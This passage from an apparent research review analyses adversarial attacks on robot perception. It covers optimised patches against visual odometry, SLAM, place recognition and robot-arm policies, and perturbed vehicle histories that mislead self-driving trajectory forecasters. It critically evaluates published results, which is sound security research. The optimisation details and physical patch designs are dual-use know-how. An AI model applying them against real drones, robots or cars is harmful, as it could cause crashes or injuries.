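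The fall from 80% to 61% doesn't measure over-fitting alone. The in-sample search used all 100 flights, while each round of cross-validation used 80, and a patch made from fewer viewpoints may be weaker for that reason alone. The in-sample figure also includes some selection bias because the same flights were used to choose the patch and measure it.

### Why MPRMS did better on new flights

RMS had been the better optimisation loss on known flights, but MPRMS was better on held-out flights, both rendered and real. As the criterion for selecting the strongest patch, RMS was slightly better than MPRMS on the rendered flights, and there was almost no difference between them on the real ones.

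Nemcovsky and colleagues had expected MPRMS to have this advantage. MPRMS also covers stretches that begin later in the flight, so a patch gains less by exploiting how errors happen to build up from the start of the training flights.

A simpler explanation may be that the RMS loss gives the most weight to the first few motions, where the frames vary least because the 80 rendered training flights begin at only eight points. MPRMS gives more weight to later frames, which differ more because the flights turn by different amounts. If so, a loss that used only stretches from the start but weighted all the motions more evenly should generalise as well as MPRMS, but Nemcovsky and colleagues didn't try one.

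MPRMS might also do better because it fits the training flights more slowly, so 100 updates cause less over-fitting. But the selection step can already keep an early patch from an RMS search, which should remove much of that advantage. Over-fitting should make the selected RMS patches come from earlier in the search, so the update numbers of the selected patches would help to settle this, but the published results don't include them.

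The advantage of MPRMS as an optimisation loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared on both the rendered flights and the separate indoor flights. MPRMS also did better with all three patch sizes in a later test, but that test reused the rendered flights and so adds little evidence. The advantage of RMS as a selection criterion is less certain, because it was slight on the rendered flights and negligible indoors.

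If that advantage is real, a plausible cause is that selection is less prone to over-fitting than the search. The search adjusts hundreds of thousands of patch values, whereas selection only picks one patch out of a hundred. A selection criterion therefore has less need to guard against over-fitting, and it matters more that it resembles the reported error, as RMS does.

By that argument, the end-point error should be the best selection criterion, but it is noisy. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much in a selection criterion as lack of bias. The end-point error uses one position from each flight, while RMS combines 59, so RMS may be less noisy even though it measures something slightly different.

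### Smaller patches

Nemcovsky and colleagues repeated the rendered test with the pattern on a smaller square at the centre of the board. They left the margin black, so the clean scene was the same for all three sizes. Optimising with MPRMS and selecting with RMS gave the best result each time.

| Side of the patch | Average share of the picture | End-point error after 10 m | Multiple of the clean error |
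|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22.2% | 61% | 2.37 |
| 22.5 m | 10.2% | 48% | 1.84 |
| 18.75 m | 7.5% | 31% | 1.20 |

The patch's effect isn't proportional to its area. Reducing the patch from 22.2% to 10.2% of the picture removed about 39% of the extra error. The much smaller reduction from 10.2% to 7.5% removed about three quarters of what was left. There may be a threshold in this range below which TartanVO can rely on the rest of the picture, but three sizes are too few to locate it. The smallest patch may also need a longer search than the others.

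The patch sizes and the shares of the picture they cover also don't quite agree. A 22.5 m square has 56% of the area of a 30 m square, so it should cover about 12.5% of the picture, not 10.2%, and the smallest square should cover about 8.7%. This affects the exact point at which the effect drops, but not the general trend.

A straight line between the two smaller rendered patches predicts about 1.5 times the clean error at the indoor patch's 8.8% share, but the indoor result was 1.28 times. Patch size could therefore explain much of the gap between rendered and real footage, but probably not all of it. Nemcovsky and colleagues expect a larger patch to do correspondingly more harm on real footage, which is reasonable, though they report only one patch size indoors.

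### How new the test flights are

The test flights start from different positions than the training flights, but the building, patch position, camera, speed and attacked model are the same.

The new starting points aren't far from the training points either. All ten lie on a ring centred on the far end of a 50 m line that runs straight out from the patch. Each is 10 degrees off that line as seen from the patch, which gives the ring a radius of about 8.8 m. Neighbouring points are about 5.4 m apart and differ in direction from the patch by about 6 degrees. In most possible splits, the test point has a training point on each side, so the patch has to work from a viewpoint between those it was optimised for. This is much easier than working from a viewpoint across the street.

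The indoor flights are even closer together. They all started 7.2 m from the patch and within 8.5 degrees of straight ahead, so their starting points spanned only about 2.2 m from side to side.

The 61% is therefore good evidence that the patch doesn't depend on one exact flight, and that an attacker could succeed knowing only roughly where a drone will fly. It is almost no evidence about whether the patch would work on a different street. Testing that would require holding out whole scenes or patch positions. Nemcovsky and colleagues made separate patches for the rendered and indoor footage and don't report trying either patch on the other set.

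Research on robot arms has tested patches on data that differs more from the data used to optimise them. Tae and Lee optimised their patches for one set of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and tested them on three other sets as well. However, their patch was always at the bottom centre of the wrist camera's image, so they did not test it in new positions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) varies the patch's position, rotation and skew at random at each time step during optimisation. This favours patterns that work under many placements.

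### A patch made from the opening frames

The June 2026 study *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* holds out data by time. The attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task, makes one fixed patch from them, and leaves it in view for the rest of the task. Only the later frames count towards the result.

The program first chooses the 42 × 42 pixel region where the model's attention is highest in the last available frame. It then optimises the pattern with 50 updates on a two-part loss. One part shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and the other pushes the arm's movements in a direction that would bend its path sharply. Neither part measures whether the task fails, so this attack also maximises a substitute for the reported harm.

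The main tests attacked OpenVLA, using a separate version of the model for each of LIBERO's four task sets. Each set had ten tasks, with 100 trials per task. The table gives the percentage of trials that failed under attack, including any that would have failed without a patch.

| Opening frames used | Spatial (limit 220 steps) | Object (280) | Goal (300) | Long (520) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% |
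| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% |

Training on ten frames was often not enough, but 30 gave an average failure rate of 81%. Using 40 frames instead of 30 lowered the rate slightly on three of the four sets. The researchers suggest that on short tasks, a longer opening segment for training leaves the patch less time to do harm. Using more frames for training also leaves fewer for testing, unless the attacker optimises on some flights and tests on others.

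This test is harder than the one for visual odometry in one respect, because once the patch has pushed the arm off course, the camera records positions that never occurred in the opening frames or in a normal run. It is easier in other respects, because the attacker has already seen the same table, objects and instruction. In simulation the patch also covers the same pixels in every frame, whereas the patch on the building changes shape in the image as the drone moves.

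The study has its own selection problem, because the researchers compared several weights for the two parts of the loss on LIBERO, which they also used for the main results. Their default weights were among the best. If they chose the defaults from those comparisons, the failure rates are probably a little too high. This can't explain much of the difference from earlier attacks, though, because the strongest of the three in the comparison averaged only 59% with 30 opening frames.

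The researchers also printed an 18 cm square patch and mounted it facing the camera above a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per task in each condition. Unlike the indoor drone test, these results include the losses from printing and filming. But the researchers report no trials with an ordinary picture of the same size in the same place, so the results don't show how much of the fall the optimised pattern caused.

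## Whether an attack carries over to other models and localisation systems

Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised and tested every patch on one model, TartanVO. An attacker who doesn't know which software a robot runs would need the patch to work more widely. Researchers use the word "transfer" for four different claims about this:

- **New trajectories.** The perturbation works on other routes past the same spot, with the same model. The held-out flights of Nemcovsky and colleagues tested this.
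- **New scenes.** It works in another street or building.
- **Another model.** It works on a model that does the same job but whose gradients the attacker never used.
- **Another task.** It also disturbs a model that computes something else from the same images, such as depth instead of motion.

Papers on robot arms also use "task" for a different instruction to the same model, which is closer to a new scene.

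A rough calculation shows why a perturbation might carry over to another model in a weaker form. One PGD update moves each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that harms the attacked model $A$. With $g_{A,i}$ and $g_{B,i}$ for the slopes of the two models' losses at pixel value $i$, the predicted change in model $B$'s loss is

$$\alpha\sum_i g_{B,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{A,i})$$

Suppose all of $B$'s slopes are equally steep, and the two models' slopes have the same sign for a share $p$ of the values. The update then has $2p-1$ times the effect of an update computed for $B$ itself. At 50% agreement it has no effect, and at 60% it has a fifth of the full effect.

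### From one motion network to another

Chawla and colleagues tested whether an attack transfers between models that estimate camera motion. They perturbed KITTI images to mislead SC-Depth, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, and gave the same images to two other networks, G2S and MT-SfMLearner. G2S, like SC-Depth, is a convolutional network, which processes images with small local filters, but it was trained with GPS data to learn scale. MT-SfMLearner is a heavier network built on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, and it was trained without GPS data. Neither network was trained with SC-Depth's geometry-consistency loss.

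The untargeted perturbations, which maximised SC-Depth's training loss, did not transfer to either network. The targeted ones made both estimated paths drift more, but the paths kept their general shape. On SC-Depth itself, the attack that reversed the yaw put false loops into the path even at a limit of 1. Chawla and colleagues plot the paths from the transferred attacks but give no error figures, so readers cannot calculate how much weaker the attacks became.

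The untargeted attack may have failed to transfer because it was weak. Even at a limit of 16, it raised SC-Depth's errors only about threefold. For the targeted attacks, Chawla and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of the extra drift could come from ordinary sensitivity to noise.

In work on monocular depth estimation, perturbations did not transfer between dissimilar architectures. Attacks on motion estimation transfer slightly better, perhaps because small errors in the same direction add up along a path but not in a depth map.

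A patch has to cause errors over a whole flight with a single image, which is harder than perturbing each pair of frames separately. Chawla and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that a patch made for TartanVO would affect another VO model.

### From motion to depth

SC-Depth trains its depth and motion networks together, but a perturbation aimed at one barely affected the other. The images that raised the rotation error about 18-fold raised the depth error by only 3%. Across the three targeted attacks on motion, the depth error was at most 1.04 times its clean value.

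In the other direction, Chawla and colleagues perturbed images so that the depth network would flip its depth map horizontally or vertically. This raised the translation error to at most 1.04 times its clean value and the rotation error to at most 1.02 times. All these tests used a perturbation limit of 4.

The separation may arise because the motion network receives two images, and a slight apparent shift between them can mislead it, while the depth network receives only one. Chawla and colleagues conclude that access to one of the networks does not threaten the security of the other. That holds for the attacks they tried, each of which used a loss aimed at a single network. An attacker with access to both networks could add the two losses.

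### SLAM with a learned feature detector

GCN-SLAM combines a neural network, GCNv2, which detects and describes distinctive points in each image, with the classical software of ORB-SLAM2, which matches those points, computes the path and closes loops. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, attacked GCN-SLAM without using GCNv2's gradients. They computed the perturbations on InceptionResNetV2, an image classifier, so the attack has to carry over to a different model and a different task. For most tests they took a single step along the sign of the classifier's gradient, which changes each pixel value by $\epsilon$. The attack is black-box with respect to the SLAM system, but the attacker still has to alter the images in the robot's camera feed.

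The table gives results on five indoor recordings from the TUM dataset with $\epsilon=0.10$. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, this limit is more than six times the one in the transfer test by Chawla and colleagues. When GCN-SLAM lost track, the camera was assumed to have stayed at its last known position.

| Recording | Clean ATE | Attacked ATE | Frames lost, clean | Frames lost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
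| 360 | 0.21 m | 0.39 m | 0% | 75.8% |
| Floor | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| Desk | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0% | 0% |
| Desk 2 | 0.04 m | 0.07 m | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Room | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | 0% | 38.5% |

The attack clearly does harm, but perhaps not through a weakness that the classifier shares with GCNv2. Perturbations made with two other classifiers, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, had nearly the same effect. Gkeka and colleagues attribute the failures to noise that creates false features in flat areas and displaces real ones, differently in each frame. Strong random noise could do the same. They also found that a targeted attack was weaker when it used the same false label for every frame, which suggests that the change from frame to frame matters. They don't report a run with random noise of the same size, which would help to settle the question.

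Some results are also erratic. When the attack covered only the areas around detected objects, GCN-SLAM lost 91.9% of the frames in the Desk 2 recording at $\epsilon=0.005$ but none at $\epsilon=0.05$. Gkeka and colleagues also tried the full-image attack on DXSLAM, another system with a learned detector. On the Room recording, DXSLAM lost 51.7% of frames without an attack, 15.8% at $\epsilon=0.05$ and 97.0% at $\epsilon=0.10$. Differences between single runs of such systems are therefore poor evidence of an attack's strength.

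Even if the attack's effect on GCN-SLAM is transfer, the result doesn't extend easily to a printed patch, because the patch shows the same picture in every frame and can't scatter features differently each time.

### Robots that locate themselves by image retrieval

A retrieval-based system uses visual place recognition to find the stored photograph that best matches the robot's view, and takes that photograph's location as the robot's own. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, Li and Shang (2026) attacked systems that compress each image's description by product quantisation. In the standard version, the program cuts the description, a list of 4,096 numbers, into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 256 stored examples. Each choice takes 8 bits, so the full code is 64 bits long.

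The nearest example changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. Li and Shang replace the choice with smooth probabilities. If $f$ is one piece of the description and $c_k$ the $k$-th stored example, then

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\tau\langle f,c_k\rangle)}{\sum_j\exp(\tau\langle f,c_j\rangle)}$$

with $\tau=10$. The attack changes the image to move these probabilities away from their clean values. It takes 100 PGD steps, changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and uses white-box access to both the network and the stored examples.

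The table shows the score of a ResNet18 network on Pittsburgh250k, a set of 250,000 street images. The score is the share of images whose best match lies within 25 m of the true place.

| Code length | Clean | Ordinary PGD | Li and Shang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 81.7% | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| 32 bits | 85.2% | 59.6% | 47.1% |
| 64 bits | 87.5% | 65.4% | 54.8% |

Li and Shang's text gives 36.9% for 32-bit codes, but their results table lists that figure under 16 bits. On Tokyo24/7, a second street dataset, the score with 64-bit codes fell from 82.2% to 49.7%. These scores don't measure how far away the wrong matches were, so they can't be compared with drift in metres.

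Li and Shang ran what they call a generalisation test on eleven other place-recognition models, including NetVLAD, whose score on the Pitts30k dataset fell from 81.9% to 60.8%. But they inserted the perturbation inside each model, between two of its processing stages. The test therefore shows that these models are sensitive to changes in their internal features, not that an image made to fool one model would fool another.

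Li and Shang also ran the attack outdoors on a ground robot and a drone, with a database of 500 images. A program on the robots' computers injected perturbations once a second, and the errors relative to GPS grew. They plot these errors but don't give averages. An attacker with that much access to the computers could probably tamper with the position estimate directly.

### Why hand-designed features need other attacks

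ORB-SLAM3 finds its features with fixed rules instead of a trained network. One rule, FAST, compares each pixel with a ring of 16 pixels around it, and marks it as a corner if nine in a row are all clearly brighter or all clearly darker than it. The system then describes each corner by a string of bits, matches similar strings between frames and discards matches that don't fit the motion implied by the other matches.

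Most of these steps end in a yes-or-no decision. A tiny change to one pixel usually changes none of these decisions, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to improve the patch. Attackers therefore design pictures to exploit known weaknesses in the matching.

*Adversary is on the Road* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the AoR attack. Its patch contains many features that the detector readily selects, but they look so similar that the matcher confuses them between frames. One neural network blends these features into an ordinary-looking poster, and a second adjusts the poster to footage of the intended scene. Chen and colleagues call the attacker's access grey-box because the attacker knows which SLAM system the victim uses but not its internal details. The attacker also films the scene beforehand with the same hardware as the victim.

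Chen and colleagues tested the attack on five systems. In an office, it raised the errors of ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM from 1.4–1.6 m to 3.3–4.1 m. The error of pl-SVO rose from 5.31 to 9.88 m, and that of SVO Pro from 4.07 to 7.59 m. On a car in a rural area, ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 13.92 to 25.40 m. They give 713% as the highest error in any of their tests, but most of the increases in the office and on the car were far smaller.

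The same design worked on all five systems because they all match features or small image regions between frames. It seems to transfer less well between scenes, since the patches affected ORB-SLAM3 only slightly without the adjustment to local footage. This also suggests that an arbitrary poster would do little harm.

In *DAP* (VehicleSec 2025), Zhang and Mori use a patch whose content moves in a fixed direction and report serious deviations in feature-based VO in simulation. The feature matches can be correct, but the VO program treats the picture's movement as camera movement, which causes the error.

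Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect on ORB-SLAM3 in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*. In one simulation, a stationary camera faced a screen showing a moving pattern for 30 seconds. When the screen filled 54% of the view, ORB-SLAM3 estimated that the camera had moved 81 m with one pattern and 88 m with another. When the screen filled 46%, ORB-SLAM3 lost track with the first pattern after a false movement of about 13 m, but still estimated a movement of 93 m with the second. When most features show the same false motion, the step that discards inconsistent matches can discard the correct ones.

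The two kinds of patch require nearly opposite images. AoR relies on features that the matcher confuses, whereas Ebine and colleagues avoid repetitive patterns so that the system keeps tracking.

The 2022 attack by Ikram and others uses highly textured patches to create *perceptual aliasing*, in which different places look alike. A SLAM system may then wrongly match its current location to one it visited earlier, an error called a **false loop closure**. If the two places are 40 m apart, the system treats those 40 m as drift and bends the path between them to remove the gap. This can distort a map that was accurate until then. A VO system without loop closure is immune to this particular error. *Attacking the Loop* (Kim, Urschler and colleagues, 2023) also targets loop closure, in a graph-based form.

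Each of these attacks exploits a particular weakness in matching, so their success doesn't show that a patch optimised against TartanVO would affect ORB-SLAM3.

### A printed pattern against DUSt3R and MASt3R

None of these groups tested a patch on DPVO, DROID-SLAM or MASt3R-SLAM. In the closest experiment, Ding, Yu and colleagues (*Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, 2025) attacked DUSt3R and MASt3R with still photographs. They placed 24 objects on a printed disc and photographed each with five cameras around it. The models' task was to estimate where the cameras were.

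The disc consists of 12 identical segments, so it looks the same after every turn of 30 degrees. Ding and colleagues had white-box access to DUSt3R and optimised the segment's pattern on it to make the estimated camera directions as similar as possible. They then tested the printed disc on DUSt3R and on five models they had not used in the optimisation. The score in the table combines the accuracy of the estimated rotations and directions, and 1 is perfect.

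| Model | Ordinary tabletop | Symmetrical disc, not optimised | Optimised disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R (attacked) | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| MASt3R | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| RayDiffusion | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| RayRegression | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| RelPose++ | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| PoseDiffusion | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The optimised disc was the most harmful for every model, which is good evidence that the attack transfers between models when printed and tested physically. But the symmetrical disc made from an ordinary tabletop texture already caused 59% to 80% of the fall in each score. The symmetry hides which side of the disc a camera is on, so it can mislead any method that relies on the background.

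That ambiguity matters much less in visual odometry, where the camera turns by about a degree between consecutive frames, not 30. The result shows that a printed pattern can mislead newer feed-forward models, but it doesn't show whether a fixed patch would make MASt3R-SLAM drift.

### One patch on several robot-arm models

The most direct evidence that an optimised patch can transfer between models comes from research on robot arms. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on FastWAM, a robot-arm model whose training included predicting how the scene will change. The loss was the change in the model's internal values just before it outputs a movement. They then used the same patch on four other models without further optimisation.

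The patch was a 25 cm square under one of the objects in the task. Liu and colleagues optimised it on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long and tested it on those and on the three other LIBERO task sets, with 100 trials per set. The table gives the robot's success rate with a random patch and with the better of their two versions on FastWAM. The figures for new tasks are averages over the three other sets. Without a patch, every model succeeded in at least 85% of trials on every set.

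| Model | Random patch, same tasks | Optimised patch, same tasks | Random patch, new tasks | Optimised patch, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (attacked) | 42% | 11% | 69% | 40% |
| LaWAM | 82% | 19% | 96% | 43% |
| Cosmos Policy | 68% | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 71% | 10% | 93% | 63% |
| $\pi_0$ | 44% | 7% | 87% | 32% |

On the tasks used to optimise it, the patch harmed the other models about as much as it harmed FastWAM. On new tasks it did less harm, but still far more than the random patch. In this test, changing the tasks weakened the attack more than changing the model did, a difference that a single average would hide.

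The attack had less effect in some cases than on average. On LIBERO-Spatial, FastWAM succeeded in 49% of trials with the optimised patch and 55% with the random one, so optimising the patch added little. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 80% of trials on that set.

The patch's effect also depends on where it lies. When Liu and colleagues moved it to three fixed positions on the table, FastWAM's average success rate rose from 32.5% to between 73% and 86%. A random patch under the object did more harm, with a success rate of 62%. But the optimised patch still worked when they moved it from under one object to under another in the same task. The robots completed only 7 of 300 trials in those tests, and in about 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly.

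The attack may transfer so well partly because of what the models have in common. Without a patch, all five succeed in more than 90% of LIBERO trials on average, so they probably learned from similar demonstrations, and the test scenes come from the same simulator. Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot arm. Their study suggests that using a different model may not be enough protection, but it doesn't test navigation, where a patch has to bias many small motion estimates instead of spoiling one grasp.

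## Attacks on the prediction of other agents' trajectories

Most trajectory prediction models take coordinates as input, so an attacker has no image to patch and must change the observed motion instead. In the usual scenario, the attacker drives a car near a self-driving one and follows a slightly altered path, which the self-driving car's model then uses as the history for its prediction.

On nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, researchers usually give the forecaster four past positions, half a second apart, and ask it to predict the next twelve. The attacker can therefore choose only eight coordinates, compared with hundreds of thousands of values in a patch.

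Even so, small changes can have large effects. Suppose a forecaster simply assumes constant velocity and extends the line through the last two positions, $p_{-1}$ and $p_0$:

$$\hat p_k=p_0+k\,(p_0-p_{-1})$$

If the newest position shifts sideways by $\delta$, the forecast for step $k$ shifts by $(k+1)\,\delta$. A 0.23 m shift moves the forecast for step 12, six seconds ahead, by about 3 m. If all the past positions shift by the same 0.23 m, the forecast moves by only 0.23 m. Learned forecasters are more complicated, but many also depend heavily on the newest positions.

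### How far an observed path may deviate

The change to the attacking car's path must be small enough that the car is still performing the same manoeuvre. If the car really swerves towards the next lane, a forecast of a lane change is reasonable and shows no weakness in the model. A real car must also be able to drive the altered path.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, set limits that several later studies adopted or criticised. No position may move by more than 1 m, because the lanes in their data are about 3.7 m wide and the cars about 1.7 m, which leaves a centred car 1 m of room on each side. They also keep speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes within three standard deviations of their means over the dataset.

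On nuScenes, the resulting limit on sideways acceleration is 0.94 m/s². If a car is driving straight and only its newest position shifts sideways by $\delta$, its computed acceleration changes by $\delta/0.5^2=4\delta$. The limit therefore allows a shift of about 0.23 m, as in the example above, which is much less than the permitted metre. The limit on changes in acceleration reduces the allowed shift further. The check also covers three unaltered positions on either side of the altered stretch, so the path can't end with a jump.

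If a perturbation exceeds any limit, the program multiplies the whole perturbation by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfies every limit. For example, if one position is shifted by 1.25 m and the limit is 1 m, the factor is 0.8, and every other change also shrinks by a fifth. The patch attack on TartanVO instead clips only the values that are out of range.

Limits taken from data can also be too loose, because recorded positions contain errors. At two positions per second, a 0.5 m error in one position creates a false acceleration of 4 m/s². For Apolloscape, another city dataset, Zhang and colleagues arrive at a limit of 9.9 m/s² along the direction of travel, about the most that a top sports car can reach.

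### Searching for a harmful history

Zhang and colleagues optimise for six kinds of error, one at a time. Two are the average and final displacement errors. The other four measure how far the forecast deviates to the left, right, front or rear of the car's true path. With $p_\alpha$ for the forecast position, $s_\alpha$ for the true one, $L_O$ for the number of forecast steps and $R_\alpha$ for a unit vector in the chosen direction, the directional error is

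$$D=\frac{1}{L_O}\sum_{\alpha}(p_\alpha-s_\alpha)^{\top}R_\alpha$$

The white-box attack uses PGD with up to 100 updates. The black-box attack uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves ten candidate perturbations through the permitted range and draws each towards the best solutions found so far. This attack needs the model's forecasts but not its gradients.

The attacks were tested on three forecasters, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, using 100 scenarios from each of three datasets: Apolloscape, NGSIM (motorway traffic) and nuScenes. The table gives the average displacement error in metres before and after the white-box attack. The forecasts cover 3 seconds on Apolloscape, 5 on NGSIM and 6 on nuScenes, so errors are comparable only within a column.

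| Model | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with a map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

Zhang and colleagues report average increases of 167% in this error and 150% in the final error. Individual increases in the table range from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. The largest percentage increases occur where the error without an attack is smallest.

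On Apolloscape and NGSIM, Trajectron++ was the most accurate forecaster without an attack, but FQA was more accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA's reliance on the last two positions, which makes changes to the earlier ones ineffective. Trajectron++ uses more features of the motion, and a change to any position affects them.

They also conclude that a map makes a forecaster less sensitive to the attack because an attacker can't alter the map. They write that the map reduced the average error of Trajectron++ by 22% on clean data and 31% under attack, but their results table gives 49% and 22%. According to the table, the attack added 4.1 m of error with the map and 3.4 m without it. The map improved the forecasts, but these figures don't show that it reduced the attack's effect.

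On Apolloscape, the black-box attack did about as much harm as the white-box one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space. Gradients are much more useful to an attacker who has to set every pixel of a patch.

Tighter limits on how far each position could move weakened the attack on Apolloscape but did not stop it. The average displacement error rose by 239% with a 1 m limit and by 86% with a 0.2 m limit. The mean sideways deviation fell from 2.49 to 0.95 m when the attack had to distort every forecast over three seconds instead of a single one. Successive forecasts share most of their past positions, so one set of changes has to work for all of them, much as one patch has to work in every frame.

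A perturbation made for one forecaster often affected another, but the strength of the effect varied. Zhang and colleagues divide the error on the new model by the error on the original model and average this ratio over the six kinds of error. Perturbations made for the other two models scored 61% and 65% on FQA, but only about 16% on Trajectron++. The score includes the new model's ordinary errors, so a perturbation that had no effect would still score about 7% or 8% on Trajectron++.

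### Why the direction of an error matters

In this example, a robot car drives in the left lane, level with another car in the right lane and at the same speed. Both cars are 1.7 m wide and centred in 3.7 m lanes, which leaves 2.0 m between them. The other car will drive straight on. The table compares three wrong forecasts of its path over six half-second steps, with distances in metres.

| Error in the forecast | Average error | Final error | Average shift to the left | Predicted side gap at the end |
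|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts left by 0.5 m per step | 1.75 | 3.0 | +1.75 | None: the cars overlap by 1.0 m |
| Drifts right by 0.6 m per step | 2.10 | 3.6 | −2.10 | 5.6 |
| Runs ahead by 0.5 m per step | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

An attacker who maximises the average error would choose the rightward drift, which gives the robot no reason to react. The leftward drift has a smaller average error, but it produces a false prediction of contact two seconds ahead, which may make the robot brake hard. The forward error has the same average as the leftward one but is harmless here. An error along the lane could matter if one car were following the other.

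Two cases described by Zhang and colleagues show, with a real forecaster, that errors of almost equal size can lead to either needless or late braking. In one, the attack increased the leftward error from 0.18 to 1.27 m. GRIP++ then predicted a false lane change into the self-driving car's path, and the planner's rules required braking at 12 m/s². In the other, the attacking car was changing lanes, and a rightward error of 1.22 m hid the lane change for an extra 2.5 seconds.

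Zhang and colleagues take an average deviation of 1.85 m, half a lane's width, as the point at which an attack is likely to affect driving, and 62.2% of their attacks exceeded it. This threshold is only a rough guide. The leftward drift in the table would fall below it despite ending in a predicted collision, and half a lane's width has no particular meaning for errors along the lane.

Later attacks specify the false forecast in more detail. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2023) searches for a trajectory history that makes the model predict a path the attacker has chosen. *EL-Attack* (2025) also criticises plain distance as an objective for ignoring direction.

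### Keeping the path drivable

Instead of moving positions and then checking the result, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, change how the attacking car accelerates and steers. They use the kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of a vehicle's motion. With $v$ for speed, $\theta$ for heading, $a$ for acceleration, $\kappa$ for the curvature of the path and $\Delta t$ for the time step, it computes the next state as

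$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t,$$
$$p_{t+1}=p_t+v_t\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta_t,\ \sin\theta_t)$$

At 10 m/s, a curvature of 0.005 per metre held for half a second turns the car by 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees. After another 10 m, the car is about 0.25 m to the side of its original path. An early change in steering therefore displaces all later positions, as an early rotation error does in visual odometry. Every step in the model is differentiable, so PGD can use the gradient of the forecast error to adjust $a$ and $\kappa$ while keeping both within the limits of a real vehicle.

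Positions recorded twice a second are too sparse to estimate acceleration and curvature reliably. Cao and colleagues therefore first reconstruct a denser path that passes close to the recorded points and is consistent with the vehicle model. The attack then maximises the average distance between the forecast and the true path. Penalty terms discourage paths that come close to other vehicles, stray more than about 1 m from the original path or exceed the vehicle's limits.

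The tests covered AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a map, in 150 nuScenes scenes. The abstract reports increases of more than 50% in general error measures and 37% in planning-aware ones. The general measures include the displacement errors and the share of forecasts that leave the road. The planning-aware versions weight each forecast's error by how strongly it affects the self-driving car's plan, so errors about cars that aren't obstacles count little. For AgentFormer with a map, the average displacement error rose from 1.83 to 3.39 m, or 85%, and its planning-aware version from 1.38 to 2.05 m, or 49%. Much of the added error therefore seems to concern cars that matter less to the plan, which isn't surprising, since the attack's loss rewards error in any direction.

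Cao and colleagues showed how much the limits matter by running the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues on the same scenes. About 10% of its paths against AgentFormer with a map required impossible steering. The table gives the average displacement error for that model.

| Attack | Average error | Paths with impossible curvature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 0% |
| Earlier attack, original limits | 2.34 m | 10% |
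| Earlier attack, limits of a real vehicle | 1.88 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, starting state fixed | 3.39 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, current state fixed | 2.23 m | 0% |

With realistic limits, the earlier attack had almost no effect. AdvDO found drivable paths that did far more harm, so the earlier attack's search had missed them. The shrinking step may be part of the reason, because one infeasible position causes it to weaken the whole perturbation. In the last row, the car had to end its altered history in its original state, and most of the added error disappeared, which shows that the attack depends heavily on the newest position and motion.

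AdvDO can also affect forecasts of cars the attacker doesn't control, because the models account for interactions between vehicles. This effect was small. For AgentFormer, the average error for the other cars was 2.03 m under attack, compared with a clean error of 1.83 m. When Cao and colleagues added a rule-based planner that replanned every half-second, it collided in 12 of the 150 scenes under attack. They don't report how many collisions occurred in the same scenes without the attack.

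The direct loss, here the forecast error, also seems to work well for attacking forecasters. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds that maximising this error is more effective than maximising changes in a model's internal variables. On robot arms, by contrast, Tae and Lee's loss on an internal velocity worked best. The forecast error may be easier to optimise because it depends on only a few input positions.

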